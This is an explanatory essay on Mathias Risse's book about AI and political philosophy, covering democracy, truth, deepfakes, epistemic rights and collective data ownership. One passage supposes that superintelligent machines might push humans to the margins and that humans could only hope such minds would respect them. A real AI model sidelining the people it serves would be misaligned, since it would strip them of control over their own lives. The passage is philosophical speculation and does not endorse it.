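# Mathias Risse's "Political Theory of the Digital Age": AI, democracy, justice and the moral status of machines

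## What the book sets out to do and where it starts

In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (Cambridge University Press, February 2023), Mathias Risse asks what digital technology, especially artificial intelligence, means for the old questions of political philosophy: who should rule, what citizens owe one another, which rights people have, and who belongs to the political community. Risse, a philosopher who works on human rights and global affairs, holds the Berthold Beitz chair at Harvard. He last checked his web sources in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text generator he names is the older GPT-3.

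The eleven chapters move from the present towards a speculative future. Chapters 1 and 2 introduce the main concepts, chapter 3 deals with democracy and chapter 4 with truth. Chapters 5 to 8 concern rights over knowledge, including in relation to deepfakes (video, images or sound made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen) and surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy that collects data on behaviour to predict, change and profit from it. Chapter 9 covers the control of data, chapter 10 the meaning of life, and chapter 11 the moral status of machines, that is, whether their interests could count for their own sake.

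Risse calls the discussions exploratory and says he wants to help set an agenda. He discusses two large subjects only briefly. He thinks other writers had already covered algorithmic discrimination well, and he takes no position on the risk that AI might end human life because he had not decided whether to call for a halt. He assumes that rivalry between states will keep development going anyway.

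Risse chose the word "theory" for his title because political theorists, as he uses the term, give up some depth of argument for breadth, and he thinks a new field needs breadth. Ryszard Stemplowski (2023), in *Teoria polityczna w erze cyfrowej?* ("Political theory in the digital age?"), thinks that philosophy is the wider discipline and that Risse's usage reflects how American universities divide their departments, though he adds that the distinction matters little.

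### The Rawlsian starting point

Risse begins with John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped modern liberal thought about equality. Rawls saw society as a system of cooperation among free and equal citizens. They are free because they can make claims on institutions and take responsibility for their own lives, and equal because no artificial barrier keeps anyone from taking part. Together they produce goods that none could produce alone: rights, opportunities, offices, income and wealth, and the public recognition that supports self-respect. Police and courts enforce the rules for dividing these goods, and nobody deserves the family or talents they were born with, so Rawls concluded that the shares should be equal unless an unequal division benefits everyone.

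Rawls makes this precise with two principles. The first gives each person the same claim to a full set of basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls called the latter condition the Difference Principle. The basic liberties take priority over the second principle, and fair opportunity takes priority over the Difference Principle.

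Suppose a society can choose among three economic systems. Two groups of equal size would earn 10 and 10 under the first, 30 and 15 under the second, and 60 and 12 under the third. A utilitarian who uses total income as a stand-in for well-being would pick the third. A follower of Rawls would pick the second, because the poorer group earns the most under it. But if the second system required taking the vote away from some citizens, Rawls would reject it no matter how much people earned.

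Citizens who disagree about God and the good life still have to make basic political decisions together. Rawls's answer was public reason, the idea that citizens should justify these decisions by reasons that others with different world views can accept. It covers only fundamental matters, such as which religions to tolerate or who may vote. On this view, a believer may hold that her religion is true but still owe her fellow citizens a different kind of argument about who may vote. Rawls thought such disagreement was permanent and did not put it down to stupidity or bad faith, since evidence on the deepest questions is hard to weigh and people's different experiences affect how they weigh it. Critics reply that committed believers cannot be expected to see rival doctrines as reasonable, or that no neutral standpoint exists. Risse takes these objections seriously but answers that any pluralist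 society organised differently will oppress some of its members. His answer gives a reason to want public reason to work but does not show that a neutral standpoint exists.

Risse finds two gaps in this tradition. Liberals have treated technology as background, and they have said little about citizens as "knowers and knowns", his terms for people as holders of information and as the subjects of it. Someone who searches the web is a knower, and she becomes a known when a company logs the search. Rawls's theory has room for both topics, so Risse adds to it rather than replacing it. He borrows from the Marxists and Martin Heidegger to discuss technology. For knowledge, he draws on Michel Foucault, the French theorist of knowledge and power, and on science and technology studies. He treats superintelligence, a machine intelligence well beyond human ability across most fields, as a further subject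 that Rawls never considered.

Risse draws on both Marx and Rawls, an unusual pairing. Giuseppe de Ruvo, an Italian reviewer, suspects that their opposed views of the market muddle the economic argument. Risse points out that both saw society as a dense web of cooperation and coercion that people can arrange well or badly. In "On the Jewish Question" (1843), Marx also separated the standpoint of the citizen from that of the private person, a distinction close to Rawls's idea of public reason. But Marx wanted to overcome that division, while Rawls accepted it as a lasting feature of modern life.

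### Why political philosophers should study technology

In *Brave New World* (2023), a short essay written for the book's publication, Risse observes that people can earn doctorates in political thought without ever reading the main philosophers of technology. He thinks this reflects a misunderstanding of the subject itself. By "political" he means whatever bears on how people create order, a fairly stable arrangement for exercising power. Tools and networks fall within the study of order if they affect who can get whom to do what. Risse has to show that they have this effect, and he takes most of his material from Marxists.

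Marx set out his theory of history in the preface to his *Critique of Political Economy* (1859). The forces of production are at the base: land, raw materials, tools, machines, and human labour with its skills. These explain the relations of production, meaning who owns what and who works for whom, and those relations explain law, government and the prevailing ideas. When an economic system starts to hold back productive power, revolution follows. Marx had written more bluntly in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Risse says technology is political in a "foundational" sense in this theory, because Marx could not describe political order without it.

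Marx offers an example of a political theory that includes technology from the start, but he does not prove that technology determines politics. Joshua Cohen, whom Risse cites, objected that people who pursue their own interests may not together raise society's productive power, and that whether they do depends on the very laws and institutions Marx meant to explain. Marx also did not think that a particular machine fixes a political order, since he expected socialists to keep using capitalist equipment. Risse grants that the theory may overstate the role of production, and he keeps the more modest question of how devices shape the workings of power.

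Herbert Marcuse, who had studied under Heidegger, wanted to explain why Marx's revolution never came. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that mass entertainment and consumer goods had absorbed the working class, and that people had come to identify with their cars and hi-fi sets and lost the habit of criticism. As de Ruvo reads the chapter, communications media carry messages but also create a world in which the messages of the powerful circulate freely. Risse calls this the "enframing" sense, after Heidegger's word for an outlook in which everything appears as a resource, as the Rhine does to the builders of a hydroelectric plant.

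This is thin evidence. Marcuse described a society "nearly" closed to opposition, and that qualifier lets his theory accommodate any counterexample, including the student rebels of the 1960s who admired him. Risse admits that theories this broad are hard to test conclusively, and he values them as warnings. Yet he writes that citizenship is in good shape only if people can say with confidence that such dystopias are not coming true. It is unclear how anyone could meet that standard, because a theory too broad to confirm is just as hard to rule out.

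Smaller cases support Risse's argument better. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg pointed out that when owners install machines that unskilled workers can run, they weaken those workers' bargaining power, and that a change of ownership alone would not cure the resulting alienation. Judith Wajcman, who studies technology and gender, described how the obstetrical forceps helped surgeons, who were by custom men, take over work that midwives had done for millennia. Risse speaks of an "interactive" sense in which technology shapes relations among people. A Rawlsian can accept this without accepting Marxism, as long as the technology affects people's standing as citizens. Some of the stock examples are doubtful, though. Risse notes that scholars have questioned the accuracy of Langdon Winner's often-repeated account of how Robert Moses's parkways kept some people out.

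The example in the title of Risse's chapter 2 is the Amish, a Protestant community in North America that Stemplowski puts at about 300,000 people. Amish communities bar technologies they suspect would loosen community ties, make members dependent on government or outsiders, or get in the way of a virtuous life. They live off the electric grid, farm with horses and limit the telephone. Ems, in *Virtually Amish*, describes Old Order Amish who do adopt some new technology, such as websites for selling goods and mobile phones on the road, within limits that suit their values. Donald Kraybill and his co-authors, quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Steel-Manning the Amish*, judge that this control of technology has been moderately successful for more than a century, and only because the whole community takes part.

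The Amish therefore show that people can decide together which technologies to admit, and can keep doing so for generations, but not that a modern state could. An Amish community shares one religion and can ask whether a device serves a way of life that all members already accept. Under public reason, a pluralist state cannot use that test. The Amish also trade with a larger society that keeps inventing things whatever they decide, while humanity as a whole has no such society outside it. According to Risse, the Amish might lose their separate identity if they choose wrongly, while humanity might cease to exist.

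Risse concludes that political philosophy "must always also be philosophy of technology". His examples don't fully support the word "always". Language and climate shape power too, and few people would say that political philosophy must always also be a philosophy of each. Risse's argument depends on the scale of technology's effects, and it supports a strong claim about this century. He thinks that technology now bears so heavily on citizenship, and on whether there will be a human future, that philosophers can no longer leave it to a neighbouring field while private firms set the pace and treat people as consumers.

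### Digital lifeworlds and the three stages of life

Risse calls the present condition the digital lifeworld, meaning the everyday social setting of people whose lives are shaped by electronic devices and digitally coded information. "Lifeworld" comes from phenomenology, the philosophical movement that describes experience as people live it. Risse writes that lifeworlds were entirely analog until the 1940s. Now devices link people across the globe, sensors record what they do, and machines, once an addition to ordinary reality, have become part of it.

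Risse places this condition in a longer history using a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark, who treats life as a self-replicating system that processes information, with the body as its hardware and knowledge and skills as its software. In Life 1.0, which includes bacteria, both change only by evolution. In Life 2.0 the hardware still evolves, but the software can be designed. Humans, for example, learn languages and trades and store what they learn for their children. Beings in Life 3.0 would redesign their bodies as well. Risse uses the scheme to separate the problems of existing, specialised AI from those that would arise if machines matched or surpassed people in every domain. He does not predict that Life 3.0 will come.

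Stemplowski complains that Risse never fully explains the classification. He asks when humanity was ever in Life 1.0, or whether the label fits only other beings, and he takes "Life" to be short for "lifeworld". Risse defines the terms on the third page of chapter 1 but answers the question about humanity only near the chapter's end, where he mentions bacteria. Stemplowski's stronger objection is that taking a medicine already alters the body's physical state. If medicines count as redesign, the line between Life 2.0 and Life 3.0 blurs. Risse concedes that the distinctions are not neat and suggests that one could speak of Life 2.1 or 2.15. The scheme works as a rough timeline but would be a poor test of what a particular being is.

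### Knowledge as a flow of information

If machines may one day share political life, it matters whether they can know anything. Philosophers since Plato have tried to define knowledge as true belief plus some justification, but these definitions keep failing because a justified belief can be true by luck. Risse gives the example of a thirsty walker who sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and happens to find some under a rock when he arrives. His belief was true and he had grounds for it, but few people would say he knew there was water there.

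Risse turns to the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) did without justification. Let *r* be a signal and *k* what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

The signal makes certain what was uncertain before. Someone knows that *s* is *F* when the information that *s* is *F* causes or sustains their belief that it is. The walker does not know there is water, because a mirage does not make its presence certain. Dretske wanted a definition under which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without being able to defend them in argument. Risse thinks artificial intelligence could also know things under this definition, and he links it to the work of the historian John Durham Peters, for whom the modern state became a knower once it had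 statistics.

Dretske's definition of knowledge removes one obstacle to machine knowledge, the need to give reasons, but leaves two others that Risse underplays. The first is belief. Risse is right that information requires no capacity for belief, but knowledge as Dretske defines it does. Dogs plausibly have beliefs. Risse himself denies that bureaucracies do, so by Dretske's definition they hold information without knowing anything, and machines would also need beliefs before they could know anything. The second obstacle is certainty. The definition requires a probability of 1, and machine-learning systems mostly deal in likelihoods, such as 95 per cent.

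### How reviewers received it

On its page for Risse's book, Cambridge University Press quotes Kristen Collins, who in *The Review of Politics* called it "an excellent contribution to a burgeoning literature", and Guilherme Thudium, who in *International Affairs* found it "extremely timely" while granting that it lacks some of the answers. Publishers select praise, but reviewers elsewhere were also broadly favourable. Stefan Kehlenbach, in *Perspectives on Politics* (2024), considered the attention to knowledge Risse's main contribution, though he doubted that Risse could rely on public reason as heavily as he does and accused him of technological determinism. Alexander Dolgov (2023), in *Brave New Digital World*, a Russian review, worried that the book covers so many topics that readers can't tell which is central. He preferred the rereading of classic authors to the speculation about the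 future. His worry is fair, since the book ranges from voting machines to the meaning of life, though Risse could reply that he meant it to be broad because he was setting out an agenda. That agenda has lasted, and *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, is organised around justice, democracy and rights, all of which Risse discusses. Linda Eggert (2025), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thought the book's deeper concern was with the ambitions of political philosophy and whether its practitioners are asking the right questions. Risse thanks her in his acknowledgments, among those who commented on the material or organised events about it.

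## AI, democracy and truth in public debate

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, the third chapter of his book, Risse examines democracy's "materiality", the objects people need to practise it, whereas political theorists usually treat democracy as an ideal or a set of institutions. He thinks AI will change those objects, and with them how people make decisions together.

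### The devices of democracy

In ancient Athens, each of ten artificial tribes sent fifty men a year to a Council of 500, which ran the city's daily business. Officials picked the men by lot, using a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of thin slots. Athenians timed speeches with a water clock, voted on juries with bronze discs, and scratched names on bits of pottery to expel someone who had grown too prominent. The lottery mattered most, because regularly replacing officeholders with men chosen by chance kept any faction from staying in power. The system also depended on enslaved people, who did much of the work and so gave citizens time for public business, and it gave women no political role.

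In the early United States, distance kept government and society so far apart that one historian spoke of a "quarantine", which eased only as the post and newspapers improved in the nineteenth century. Americans once used beans, pebbles and bullets as ballots, and later paper slips that the parties printed, with symbols for people who could not read. In 1856 the Australian colony of Victoria introduced a secret ballot that officials printed, and by 1896 most Americans used one. Politicians who paid for votes could no longer check that they had got them. But voters now had to read, which made voting harder for immigrants, formerly enslaved people and the poor. The ballot paper supports Risse's claim better than the water clock does, because a new design changed who could vote and made votes harder to buy.

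Risse denies that better technology and democracy are "natural allies", drawing on the political scientist David Stasavage. Early rulers often governed with councils because they needed their subjects to tell them what the land produced. Once officials could survey fields and keep good records, they could tax people without asking them, so advances in writing, mapping and farming often helped autocrats who had competent bureaucracies. Stasavage thinks that democracies that were already well established ran less risk. The historian Yuval Noah Harari adds that twentieth-century dictatorships were held back because concentrating information in one place was inefficient, and that AI might remove this handicap. His suggestion about AI is a conjecture, whereas Stasavage's claim rests on a long historical record.

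Risse still thinks large democracies need technology more than small ones did. Their citizens tend to see the state as remote, and their executives tend to gather too much power. He thinks neither problem can be eased without good communications. As de Ruvo puts it, democracy and technology are neither natural allies nor mortal enemies. Stemplowski doubts that it makes sense to call them allies at all, since that treats them like people. This objection barely affects Risse's argument, because he brings up the phrase to reject it.

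### The Grand Democratic AI Utopia

Risse imagines a system he calls the Grand Democratic AI Utopia to see how far AI might go. It has a record of every citizen's views and gives citizens the information they need to take part in government. It connects people who disagree, detects fraud and corruption immediately, removes misleading arguments and collects the votes. Citizens give their opinion on many separate questions instead of choosing one candidate from a list. When confidence in the government falls below a set level, the system calls an election. Algorithms replace judges. In this scenario, some countries let citizens opt out, while others punish people whose privacy settings keep them out of the system.

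Risse knows of no serious scholar who is asking for this, but he expects that someone will. Human brains evolved for life in small groups, so it is tempting to let something better suited to a complicated world run it. He thinks this temptation rests on a mistake about intelligence. Researchers do not agree that there is only one kind, so he considers it illusory to expect a machine to beat every human method of collective choice by being more intelligent. This is his weakest objection, because a machine could count votes faster or catch more fraud than officials do now without having any single, pure form of intelligence, and many such gains together might be worth having.

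His worry about citizens is more serious. A society that builds such a system may spend its money on the system and neglect educating its citizens. Risse says it would ideally do both, but he expects people to leave more and more decisions to the system once it works. Whether they would is an empirical question, and he offers no data on it. But for anyone who values democracy as a way of life, leaving those decisions to the system would be a loss even if it made excellent ones.

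He also points out, recalling George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that a government would need enormous new powers to run the system and could abuse them or lose them to someone else. Stemplowski agrees, and describes the result as verging on totalitarianism "of the people, by the people, for the people". Risse's own sketch contains this danger, since a state that punishes citizens for keeping their views private has already taken a basic liberty from them.

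A further objection draws on Risse's later discussion of algorithms that help to decide on parole, mortgages and job applications. He says that democratic ideals require reasons, and that when people cannot follow what an algorithm does, it is unclear what would count as an explanation. In her review, Kristen Collins applies this point to the utopia. It has most force against the automated judges, because a judge who sends someone to prison has to explain why. Voters in a secret ballot owe nobody an explanation, and a machine that adds up their votes only needs to be accurate.

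### More modest proposals

After rejecting the utopia, Risse asks what AI could do for democracy in three areas: public debate, political power and the economy. On public debate, he complains that the places where people now argue belong to private companies, which design them to attract clicks. He takes up the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's idea of digital public infrastructure, which Risse compares to "parks and libraries for the internet". Local, public-serving institutions could run these spaces, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy platform as models, or governments could fund nonprofit corporations to run them. The spaces would bring together people who disagree, and anyone who posted synthetic media there would have to make clear how it was made.

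On political power, Risse collects cases in which digital tools have already helped. Iceland crowdsourced a proposal for a constitution in 2011. In Taiwan, a process called vTaiwan helped officials, citizens and companies such as Uber and Airbnb negotiate with one another. France used digital tools in its Great National Debate of 2019. Risse would add AI systems that improve public services and give politicians a more accurate picture of what citizens need. But this doesn't fully address the problem he raises. He cites research that found no correlation between American policy and the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens when these differ from those of the affluent. If lawmakers are ignoring those citizens, a more accurate picture of their needs will not make them listen. Risse seems to see this, since he adds that holding politicians to account would presumably take broad grassroots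 movements.

Risse's economic worry is that AI could weaken workers' bargaining power. Landowners and factory owners needed large numbers of workers, so they had to avoid losing too many. Risse fears that if AI does the work, people whose labor is no longer needed could soon be shut out of politics too. He calls for sustained policies on taxation, health care, education and digital infrastructure, and wants the state and civil society to harness the large technology companies. De Ruvo thinks the economic governance of platforms is the subject Risse handles least effectively.

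Stemplowski objects more generally that Risse describes the public sphere he wants but gives citizens no new way to build it. This is largely right. Risse takes the main idea from Zuckerman and the examples from existing projects, and he does not explain why people would leave commercial platforms for public ones. An agenda-setting book can leave such questions to others, but they still need answers. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, judges that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation in ways that serve democracy. If so, the obstacle is less the software than the limited capacity of the public bodies that would have to run it.

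### Is there a right to truth?

Anyone who builds a system to remove misleading arguments must first decide which arguments are misleading, and public platforms would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Risse takes up the underlying question in his next chapter, *Truth Will Not Set You Free*, which asks whether people have a right to truth. People already have one in some settings. At a conference at Harvard Kennedy School, Risse gave the example of mass atrocities, whose victims are entitled to know who did what to whom, and also mentioned medical ethics and testimony under oath. He asks how much further the right extends.

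Risse's main argument for a broad right concerns repetition. Søren Kierkegaard thought that people shape their lives through what they repeat, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a "remembering self" that turns events into a story. Risse combines these ideas. If people become who they are partly through what they repeatedly do and hear, then software that repeats falsehoods to carefully chosen audiences can help shape who they are. His chief example is Donald Trump's claim that he had won the 2020 election, which more than 60 per cent of Republican voters accepted in mid-2021.

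Risse draws on Friedrich Nietzsche to argue against a right to truth. Nietzsche saw two drives in human beings. The will to truth helps people find water and avoid danger, while the will to value leads them to look for an account of the world in which they have a place. The two rarely conflict in everyday matters, but on larger questions the truth may offer no comfort, and most people then prefer a comforting account. They tell flattering stories about themselves, and nations do the same about their founding. Religions and other complete worldviews also give people a place in the world. Risse reasons that at most one of these worldviews could have lasted because it was true, since they contradict one another. He predicts "mayhem" if a right to truth came to dominate politics, and points to the wars of religion.

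Risse uses public reason to limit the role of truth without abandoning it. Citizens who argue within public reason leave aside whether anyone's religion is true, but they can still rely on ordinary facts. Following the philosopher Joshua Cohen, Risse separates truth in this ordinary sense from the metaphysical question of what makes any statement true. A Catholic and an atheist can agree on who got more votes without agreeing on the metaphysics.

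Risse's argument from storytelling proves less than he needs. It counts against a duty to believe only what is true, and against a state that corrects everyone's beliefs. But a right to truth could be just a right not to be lied to by officials or companies, which would let people keep whatever stories they liked. Risse's own exceptions for particular settings come close to such a right.

Risse changed his position on a right to truth in politics, or at least his wording. In the abstract of an October 2021 talk (Harvard Kennedy School, 2021), he still affirmed "a right to the truth in political matters", though a heavily constrained one. In the book, he prefers to call truthfulness in public life a very important value that needs "vigorous legal protection". He now thinks that rights fit cases in which particular people have a claim, as the family of a murdered prisoner does. A lie about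 an election harms the public as a whole, and if it violated a right, it would be hard to say whether everyone who repeated it was guilty. He supports legal action against prominent people who spread systematic falsehoods about election results, and wants citizens to have ready access to historical and social facts.

The first of these reasons is not decisive, because election fraud also harms the public as a whole, yet each citizen has a right to vote. The second is stronger, because a law against everyone who repeats a falsehood would be unworkable. In practice, much may depend on who could go to court. If truth were a right, any voter might sue, whereas a law protecting a public value could leave enforcement to prosecutors.

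Stemplowski objects that Risse does not distinguish error from lying. People who are mistaken don't mean to say anything false, and Stemplowski considers falsehood especially dangerous when it is deliberate. He reports finding the word "error" only once in the discussion, in a remark about teachers and pupils. He overlooked at least one other use, in the pages on Nietzsche, and Risse does distinguish deliberate disinformation from misinformation in the chapter on democracy. But the objection matters once Risse proposes legal penalties. A politician might sincerely believe a false story about a stolen election, and Risse does not say whether the law should punish sincere believers as well as liars.

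### Deepfakes

Risse based his sixth chapter, *Beyond Porn and Discreditation*, on an article he published with Catherine Kerner in 2021. They looked beyond the uses that had made deepfakes notorious. A museum in Florida had used the technology to recreate Salvador Dalí, who talked to visitors, and a British charity had used it to show David Beckham delivering a message about malaria in nine languages. Voice cloning can restore speech to people who have lost it through illness. Kerner and Risse also imagined ordinary people making films that only a studio could once afford, but they doubted that the benefits of deepfakes would make up for the harm.

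Kerner and Risse's main example of harm to an individual is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In April 2018 someone put her face into a pornographic video, which spread across India. The actress was younger and had different hair, and Kerner and Risse think most people could tell that it was not Ayyub. The video still humiliated her and damaged her authority as a journalist, so a label saying "fake" would have helped her only a little. Regina Rini and Leah Cohen examine this kind of harm in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022). They describe pornography that digitally combines parts of different women into pliable characters who cannot consent to how they appear, and treat this as a form of objectification.

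Deepfakes also weaken video as evidence. Rini called video an "epistemic backstop", something people could turn to when witnesses disagreed. A forger can now make a video of an event that never happened, and a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In 2018 a government minister in Cameroon called a video fake, although Amnesty International believed it showed soldiers killing civilians. Kerner and Risse put this loss in proportion by suggesting that Europeans may have had no such backstop between the decline of the oath in the Middle Ages and the arrival of photography. People managed then by judging witnesses and checking other evidence, though they did not have to run large democracies.

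The most disputed claim in the chapter is Risse's view that making a deepfake for private use is close to fantasising. Since nobody should be punished for a fantasy, he wants the law to act against distribution. Collins replies that he leaves it unclear when a video counts as a fantasy and when as a material object. She recommends the work of the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who treats non-consensual pornography as a matter of civil rights. She also notes that Risse uses Pamela Anderson, once the most searched-for person online, to show how the internet outgrew its early uses, but never mentions that Anderson was a victim of non-consensual pornography.

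Collins has the stronger argument. Unlike a daydream, a video can be copied, stolen or leaked. Kerner and Risse themselves expected people to pay companies to make deepfakes on remote servers, in which case the maker has handed the material to someone else before showing it to anyone. They also noted that blackmailers would no longer need real nude photographs to threaten a woman, and such a threat does harm even if nothing is distributed. Risse is right that the state should be slow to punish what people make and keep to themselves, as it is with private drawings. But a law that covered only distribution would come too late for some victims.

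## Rights over knowledge and control of data

Anyone whose face appears in a deepfake loses some control over what others believe about her. Risse treats this as part of a wider problem and proposes a set of epistemic rights, which concern what people may know and what others may know about them. He uses Michel Foucault's account of how societies determine what counts as knowledge to work out which of these rights people need.

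### Foucault and the four roles

The philosopher Francis Bacon thought that knowledge gives people power, and that the facts are there for anyone with the right method to find. Foucault held that power also shapes knowledge. He used "episteme" to mean what counts as knowledge in a given period, together with the rules about how to inquire and who may do so. In *Discipline and Punish* he described how governments in the late eighteenth century moved from public executions towards prisons that imposed a routine. Schools, hospitals and armies imposed similar routines, and people who follow a routine are easier to record and govern.

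The philosopher Colin Koopman applied this to computers, calling the present system of knowledge the "data episteme" and the power that goes with it "infopower". Risse adopts both terms. Someone who edits a dating profile or counts her steps with a wristband fits herself to categories that a company chose, without anyone having to force her. Risse calls people epistemic "actors", in the theatrical sense, because they seek and reveal information by following scripts they mostly did not write.

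In *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, Risse (2021) gives each person four roles. As an individual knower, she looks things up and learns. As part of a group of knowers, she helps maintain the standards by which everyone judges information, usually by going along with them. As an individual known to others, she has to manage her privacy. As a member of groups known to others, she adds her clicks and purchases to the patterns that companies and governments find across millions of people.

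Risse then uses four values to work out what each role requires: welfare, autonomy (making one's own decisions), dignity (treatment that does not humiliate or infantilise) and self-government (control over leaders). He takes these values from Cass Sunstein's work on how governments nudge citizens. He compares the results with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.

| Role | Protection in the 1948 Declaration | What Risse adds | Values |
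|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals as knowers | Freedom of thought and expression; education | Education about data and digital life; action by governments and companies against systematic falsehoods | Welfare, autonomy |
| Groups as knowers | A share in culture and science | A say in the design of the data episteme | Autonomy |
| Individuals as known | Privacy, honour and reputation | Stronger protection of personal data; safeguards against synthetic media; a right to be forgotten | Autonomy, dignity |
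| Groups as known | None | Broadly shared control over collected data | Self-government |

Data education teaches how algorithms work as well as how to use a computer. According to de Ruvo, people who learn early that algorithms work only with probabilities are less likely to become "gadget worshippers" who credit machines with powers they lack and leave decisions to them.

The right to be forgotten is missing from the 2021 list. In the book chapter of the same name, *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (2023), Risse describes it as a right to have certain information made hard to find through internet searches. This right can conflict with the rights of knowers. A surgeon may want an old disciplinary case removed from search results, while a patient choosing a surgeon may want to find it. Risse says the right must be "suitably defined", which leaves such cases open. He admits that he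 offers the whole list "manifesto-style".

### A fourth generation of human rights

Since the late 1970s, scholars and activists have sorted human rights into three generations: civil and political rights, then economic, social and cultural ones, then collective rights. They matched these to the French slogan of liberty, equality and fraternity. Other writers had already proposed a fourth generation, for concerns such as future people or genetic lineage. Risse wants it to cover digital lifeworlds, which emerged only after the earlier rights were formulated. He also thinks that Life 3.0, if it ever arrives, could plausibly grow only out of digital lifeworlds, so establishing these rights now would prepare for it. He suggests adding *intégration* to the slogan, meaning the integration of humans into a world they may share with more intelligent beings.

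Calling these rights a new generation also has a political purpose. Risse thinks China rebuilt party rule around data collection and scoring, while democracies made no comparable effort and ended up with surveillance capitalism. The new rights would be how democracies update their own systems. But most of them extend existing rights, so they are less new than the label suggests. Risse himself calls shared control over collected data the most important genuine addition.

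Risse reserves one further right for Life 3.0, the right to exercise human intelligence. Human rights have so far protected people from one another, but this one would protect people's use of their own minds, limited as evolution has left them, among beings that think far better. Risse fears that without this right those beings might keep ordinary humans at the margins, much as people now keep dogs, though the humans would know that things had once been different.

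To explain why a superior intelligence would accept such a right, Risse draws on philosophers who tried to show why life has meaning without God. Bertrand Russell found meaning in the human freedom to examine, criticise and imagine in an indifferent universe. Ronald Dworkin found value in each life because evolution produced it and other people invested care in it. Risse thinks these reasons should also count for non-human minds, especially because human intelligence would have made theirs possible. But admiration is a weak basis for a right, since people admire old forests and still cut them down. Risse concedes that humans could only hope a greater intelligence would listen.

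### Why rights are not enough

The more pressing difficulty today is that companies profit when people do not use their rights. Zuboff calls the power behind surveillance capitalism "instrumentarian". Companies with this power use many data-collecting devices and encourage people to see their own experience as something to sell. According to Dolgov, Risse wants background structures that would counter this power and help protect rights.

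One reason is that a formal right does little against a business that depends on people not exercising it. De Ruvo reports that Risse accuses technology companies of trying to keep citizens from gaining enough knowledge and independence to escape their influence. A school course on data would have to compete with products that skilled designers revise every week. The other reason is that information about one person also reveals things about her relatives, her friends and people who resemble her. Even if she shares nothing, a company can predict what she will do from what others have shared. To address this problem, Risse needs an account of who should control data.

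### The argument about data

In the book's ninth chapter, *Data as Social Facts*, Risse (2023) treats the ownership of data as a question of distributive justice, which concerns how people share the benefits and burdens of cooperation. He uses "ownership" in a moral sense, to mean who ought to control data regardless of current law. At present, whoever collects data controls them by default.

Risse starts from the claim that a single record is worth little to a company until the company can combine it with many others and find a pattern. Such a pattern is a social fact, Émile Durkheim's term for something that many people produce together, that no individual controls and that constrains each of them. Risse argues that the right to privatise social facts is limited because many people brought them about over time. He concludes that control over data patterns should be collective by default.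 Firms that collect and analyse data deserve fair pay for that work, but they may not monopolise the results.

An invented example shows why the value of data lies in patterns across many records. A lender finds that 200,000 of its borrowers moved house twice in one year and that 30,000 of them missed a payment, so it predicts that anyone who moves twice in a year has a 15 per cent chance of missing one. Marta, one of the 30,000, withdraws her record, and the prediction falls to 14.9996 per cent. If she applies for another loan and lists her addresses, the lender will still treat her as a 15 per cent risk. Even if half of the movers withdrew at random, the figure would almost certainly stay within a quarter of a percentage point of 15. Marta therefore gains almost nothing from a right to withdraw her record, and she could not sell it for much. She would gain more from a say in whether lenders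 may use house moves at all.

Risse's argument depends mostly on the claim that there are limits to privatising social facts, which is also the hardest claim to defend. Many people made the English language, yet a publisher may sell a dictionary. Others can still compile their own dictionaries, but a company with the only full set of records can keep everyone else from seeing the patterns in them. Risse's claim is therefore more convincing against exclusive control than against private use in general.

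### Oil, labour and the open sea

Other writers have compared data to things whose ownership people already understand. In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, Risse (2021) sets aside comparisons to oil, intellectual property, personhood, salvage and labour. He objects that the oil and labour comparisons hide how one person's data connect to everyone else's. A barrel of oil is worth something on its own, and whoever burns it leaves less for others. Many people can use the same data at once, which is a key reason why Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, wants societies to govern data more like a commons, with some exceptions for privacy and security. An employer loses a day's output when a worker stays at home, but the lender lost nothing it would notice when Marta withdrew. Private property fails for similar reasons. A user who owned and sold her data would also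 be selling information about other people, and at a very low price.

Risse considers Hugo Grotius a better guide. In *The Free Sea* (1609), the Dutch jurist argued that Portugal could not own the route to the East Indies, because nobody can occupy the open sea as a farmer occupies a field, and a ship that crosses it leaves just as much for others. Risse draws on this reasoning to argue that people own collectively generated patterns together.

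The comparison with Grotius's open sea supports Risse's case against private control of data patterns, but not his case for collective control. It gives a reason why no company should stop others from using a pattern that they could use without loss. But nobody is in charge of Grotius's sea, and anyone with a ship may sail it, whereas collective control includes the authority to forbid some uses. An open sea suited the Dutch East India Company, on whose behalf Grotius was writing. If data patterns were open in the same way, the companies with the most computers would gain the most. Risse had used Grotius before, to argue that humanity owns the earth in common. Olsthoorn's *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract* quotes Risse's core idea, that co-owners should have an "equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs" from what they own. Applied to data, this idea would help to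 judge whether a division is fair, but it does not settle who decides.

### The sale of Character.AI

That question came before a court through the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which runs a service where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. The company filed in Delaware in October 2026, and in November 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the planned sale. According to the California attorney general's press release, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the company had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would include chat histories linked to users' profiles and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

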